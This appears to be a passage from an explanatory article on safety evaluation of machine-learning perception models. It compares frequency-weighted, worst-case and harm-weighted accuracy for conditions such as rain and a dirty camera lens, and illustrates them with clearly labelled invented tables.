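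Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, show how a safety case might use likelihood. Their example is a network that finds the track in images from a driverless regional train. They derive a list of conditions from the operational design domain, including bad weather, poor lighting, sensor noise, and dust or droplets on the lens. Each condition has its own minimum score, which takes account of how likely and how severe the condition is. The network must reach every minimum, so good results in sunshine can't make up for bad results in fog.

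Schnitzer and colleagues list weather and dirt on the lens separately. Suppose the minimum accuracy were 80% for rain and 75% for a dirty lens. The model in the worked example would pass both tests, with 85% and 80%, although it gets only half the images right when the two coincide. The method could easily include "rain with a dirty lens" as another condition, but someone would first have to decide that the combination was likely or dangerous enough to include. Schnitzer and colleagues do recommend an additional search for unknown weaknesses, which could reveal such combinations.

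### Frequency, worst case or harm?

Researchers disagree about whether frequency should determine the score. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that it should. It considers the proportion of inputs that cause errors more useful than whether such an input exists, because hardly any network is correct for every possible change to every input and every practical application accepts some risk. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adds that testers who ignore the operational profile are likely to waste their budget on failures that rarely or never occur in use.

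Others would report accuracy on the worst configuration, which doesn't require knowing how often each configuration occurs. This can reveal a self-driving car's failures in the rain that an average over a year of mostly dry roads would hide. But the worst-case accuracy depends on which configurations the tester included, and adding one more severity level can lower it even if the model hasn't changed.

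The lowest measured accuracy is also sensitive to chance when there are many configurations. If a model's true accuracy were 80% on all 1,296 configurations and the tester ran 100 images on each, the lowest measured accuracy would probably be in the mid-60s.

A third option weights each error by the harm it causes as well as its frequency:

expected harm = Σ (frequency of the configuration) × (error rate) × (harm per error)

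The choice can change which model ranks first. Model A in this table is the one from the worked example, and Model B is slightly worse in ordinary conditions but much better when rain and dirt occur together. The harm score assumes that an error made when both are present does ten times as much harm as any other error.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: neither, rain, dirt, both | 95%, 85%, 80%, 50% | 94%, 84%, 80%, 70% |
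| Weighted by frequency (both present 3% of the time) | 92.65% | 92.3% |
| Equal weights | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| Worst condition | 50% | 70% |
| Expected harm per 1,000 images (lower is better) | 209 | 158 |

Only the frequency-weighted score favours Model A. (The ranking of robot policies in VLA-GAUGE also changed with the combination tested.) Weighting by harm makes the joint frequency matter much more. If rain and dirt were independent, the expected harm would be about 91 for both models, so Model B's advantage comes entirely from how often the two occur together.

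The factor of ten is invented, and a real one would be hard to justify precisely. Some differences in harm are obvious, though. In Dong and colleagues' traffic-light example, mistaking red for green is a safety problem, while mistaking green for red mainly affects performance. They recommend counting only safety-related errors when making a safety claim. They connect those errors to accidents using fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures lead to a failure of the whole system. If an accident requires two failures at once, the analyst again has to decide whether multiplying their probabilities is valid.

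The measure also treats successive inputs as independent, which is unrealistic for a dirty lens because it can stay dirty for the whole trip. A car that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect them in the next, but if mud is blocking the view, it may miss them for 20 frames in a row. Two models can therefore have the same error rate per image while one is far more dangerous, so a driving test should count missed pedestrians as well as misclassified frames.

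Expected accuracy is the right figure for someone who wants to know how often a photo-sorting program will make mistakes. For a car, it is better to require a minimum accuracy in each important condition, as in the train example, and to use expected harm to decide which weaknesses to repair first. Choosing the conditions and calculating the harm still require frequencies, so a report should give the frequency of each configuration beside its accuracy.

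### A model results table

Here is how such a report might look for Model A. The figures are invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals. "Valid images" are those that people could still label correctly without seeing the original.

| Condition | Accuracy on valid images | Valid images, out of all tested | Estimated frequency | Source of frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95% (93.5–96.2) | 1,000 of 1,000 | 88% (86.5–89.4) | 1,760 of 2,000 logged trips |
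| Rain only | 85% (82.7–87.1) | 1,000 of 1,010 | 7% (6.0–8.2) | 140 trips |
| Dirty lens only | 80% (77.4–82.4) | 1,000 of 1,020 | 2% (1.5–2.7) | 40 trips |
| Both | 50% (46.9–53.1) | 1,000 of 1,110 | 3% (2.3–3.8) | 60 trips |

The tester used the same number of valid images for each condition, although the conditions are not equally common. Musa's approach would allocate tests by how often each condition occurs in use, so a set of 1,000 images would contain only 30 with both rain and dirt. The standard error of accuracy on those images would then be about 9 percentage points. Dividing the 1,000 images equally would reduce it to about 3 points but raise the standard error of overall accuracy from 0.8 to 1.2 points. In a report on combinations, the gain outweighs the loss, and the tester can weight the results by frequency afterwards.

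The overall score should come with the results under other plausible weights:

| Weights | Overall accuracy | Share of errors that occur with both |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies from the fleet log | 92.7% | 20% |
| Rain and dirt independent | 93.2% | 4% |
| Both present 2.3% of the time | 92.8% | 16% |
| Both present 3.8% of the time | 92.5% | 25% |
| A city with rain during 30% of driving | 88.6% | 40% |
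| Log frequencies, with invalid images counted as errors | 92.4% | 22% |
| Equal weights | 77.5% | 56% |

The third and fourth rows have the same total frequencies of rain and dirt and differ only in how often the two coincide. For the rainy city, the chances of a dirty lens in wet and in dry weather are the same as in the log. Moving the car there lowers its accuracy by about four points, far more than the uncertainty about the joint frequency in the original city could change it. A buyer in a wet climate would therefore learn more from local weather records than from a more precise estimate of that frequency from the original fleet.

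With 4,000 valid images, the overall accuracy of 92.7% also has a sampling interval of about 91.4% to 93.9%, even if the frequencies are exactly right. Most of that uncertainty comes from the ordinary condition, with neither rain nor dirt, because it makes up 88% of use. Testing more images from that condition would make the overall score more precise, while testing more with both rain and dirt would better measure accuracy where the model does worst.
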